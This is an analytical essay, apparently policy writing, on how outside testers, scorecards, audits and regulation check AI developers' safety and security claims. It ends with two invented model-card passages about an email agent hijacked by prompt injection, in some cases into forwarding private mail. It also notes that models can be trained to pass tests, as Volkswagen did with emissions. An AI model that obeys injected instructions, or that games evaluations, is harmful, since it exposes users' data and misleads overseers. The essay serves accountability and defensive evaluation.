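The GPT-6.1 decision is still hard to dismiss as theatre because giving up a planned flagship launch is expensive, although GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and OpenAI may have lost little more than a month. The decision also rested on internal tests, so a reader who accepted only outside replication would have given OpenAI no credit for it. Consequences would be a fair criterion for security only if developers stated before testing which results would delay a launch.

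### Scores for documents and scores for defences

Several groups already score AI companies or their reports, but most measure documentation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve developers' policies for managing severe risks. It scored each policy from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

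The researchers say they assessed whether commitments were present, not whether they were good or whether the company kept them. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers work at SaferAI and disclose that the nonprofit helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Some of the evidence comes from tests of the models, so the index partly measures behaviour. But the institute had to assume that official reports were true, and it couldn't assess the protection of model weights because companies disclose so little. Some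 indicators have nothing to do with security. For example, a company can improve its information-sharing grade by answering the institute's survey or endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, and so far covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts, and say in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that it concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025, written before STREAM existed, against the checklist to find where clearer reporting would help readers.

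Many of the items would also suit security tests. A developer should state the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and which results would have disproved its conclusion. But a reporting standard can't detect false entries. Anthropic would have got credit for stating whether Claude was thinking in each test, even where the label was wrong.

Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes a way to score single claims. The auditor rates a passage from 0 to 4 in eight categories, whose weights add up to 100:

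score = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 4)

Safeguards and the risk that remains after them carry the most weight, at 18. A claim that earns 3 in every category scores 75, even if all the evidence is internal. Samadi therefore adds a separate label for confidence in the evidence, which is low if the claim depends mainly on redacted or unspecified material. This label is the most useful part of the proposal, because readers can easily mistake a well-organised card for a well-tested defence.

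| Measure | What assessors examine | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Framework scores | Published commitments | Documentation |
| STREAM | Reports of chemical and biological benchmarks | Documentation |
| Eight-category rubric | Single claims in public documents | Documentation, with a label for the evidence |
| AI Safety Index | Documents, a survey and some test results | Mostly documentation |
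| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Replies to 1,500 known attacks | Security against known jailbreaks |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Agents' behaviour under replayed attacks | Security against known injections |
| AISI's expert tests | Time and skill needed for a new jailbreak | Security against skilled attackers |

Good documents may still be a rough sign of good security. Four companies appear in the framework scores, the index and FAR.AI's leaderboard, and in all three Anthropic and OpenAI lead, followed by Google and then xAI. If documentation and security were unrelated, a ranking of the documents would match FAR.AI's order by chance about one time in twelve. But four companies is a small sample, and the two document-based measures draw on overlapping evidence.

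### Who can compel a check

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. An evaluation could last as long as the inspectors needed, regardless of the model's launch date.

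Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified outsiders assess their models for the most serious risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. They must give these evaluators adequate time, computing power and information, and they need permission to store or analyse what the evaluators type. The code makes exceptions for models already proven comparably safe, and for developers who can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

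A five-day window could easily count as "adequate". The access the code describes also includes the model version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need that version to find out what a model can do, but they have to attack the finished product to learn whether its safeguards work.

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently meet that requirement by reporting that none did. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. The auditor must see unredacted material, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. However, the auditor will check whether the developer has met its legal duties concerning its own safety framework, so a company with weak safeguards might pass if its framework promises little.

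The White House accord could bring in auditors sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The commitments are voluntary, and the companies may choose their auditors before minimum standards for internal controls are set, since those are due a month after the hiring deadline.

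To guard against lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Several contributors work for organisations that test or certify products, so they could benefit if audits became common. Their warning that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise" goes against that interest.

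### Cost, secrecy and cards written to score well

The cheapest useful test is not very expensive. FAR.AI's random attacks on Grok cost about $3,650 in API charges, and a developer pays less to query its own model, although it would also need a toolkit like FAR.AI's. Small developers can fairly object that they can't afford weeks of expert attacks, so expert testing could depend on how dangerous the model is. Brundage and colleagues take this approach, recommending level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 only for the most advanced developers. A small company with a very capable model would still face a large bill, which is a reason for governments to provide some testing themselves.

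Another objection is that detailed cards help attackers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in an article summarised by UK AISI, argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold sensitive material such as insights from jailbreaks. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) recommends that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The same arrangement would work for security claims.

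The hardest objection to answer is that developers will write cards to score well. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 51%, almost three times the median, by adopting the best commitment that any of its peers has made on each criterion. It could adopt these commitments in writing without changing any safeguards. Tests of the model itself are harder to pass through wording alone, but developers can train models to pass them. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars.

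Testers can respond by changing their attacks and keeping some of them secret. This makes scores harder to compare over time, because a worse result may come from a harder test. Gray Swan's benchmark already has this problem. Gray Swan could reduce it by running the old and new attacks once on the same model, as it did with the two versions of Shade.

### Two invented passages

The first passage below describes an invented email agent and an invented testing company.

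> Example Security attacked our email agent for 15 working days, with every safeguard running and our filter's verdicts visible. With up to 100 attempts per scenario, it hijacked the agent in 9 of 60 scenarios, compared with 4 of 60 for our previous agent. With the filter off, it succeeded in 41. After we retrained the filter, Example Security returned for five days with new attacks, which succeeded in 3 of the 60 scenarios. Two of these made the agent forward private mail, so we have launched without automatic sending. Example Security will publish its own report.

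This passage is substantive. The drop from 41 to 9 shows that the filter stopped most of what a competent attacker could do, and the developer couldn't truthfully have reported that drop if the filter had failed. The developer also disclosed that the new agent at first did worse than the old one, even though a difference of 9 to 4 could easily be chance. It let the same testers return with new attacks and removed a feature because of what they found. Readers can check all this against the testers' report.

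The passage still has weaknesses. The retest was only a third as long as the original test, so some of the improvement from 9 to 3 may come from the shorter time. Three failures in 60 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%, even if the scenarios are typical of real use. The developer also doesn't say whether it paid for the work.

The second passage is about another invented agent.

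> Security is built into every layer of our email agent. Internal and external experts spent more than 10,000 hours attacking it, supported by large-scale automated red-teaming. They found no critical vulnerabilities in the release version, and the agent blocked 99.8% of prompt injections in our test suite. We addressed all findings before launch and will keep working with leading outside partners.

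This one is empty, although a reader with a checklist might give it credit for outside testing, an attack success rate and fixes. The hours measure only effort. "Critical" has no definition, so the experts may have found several serious flaws that fell just short of it. The developer reports the 99.8% without describing the attacker or giving the number of attempts, and the test suite may consist of attacks that the developer trained the agent to resist. "Addressed" doesn't mean that anyone tried the attacks again, and readers can't ask the outside experts because the developer doesn't name them.

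The developer could have written almost every word of this about either an agent that a patient attacker can hijack in most scenarios or an agent more secure than the one in the first passage. The easiest way to find out which is true would be for the developer to name one of the outside teams and let it publish its results.
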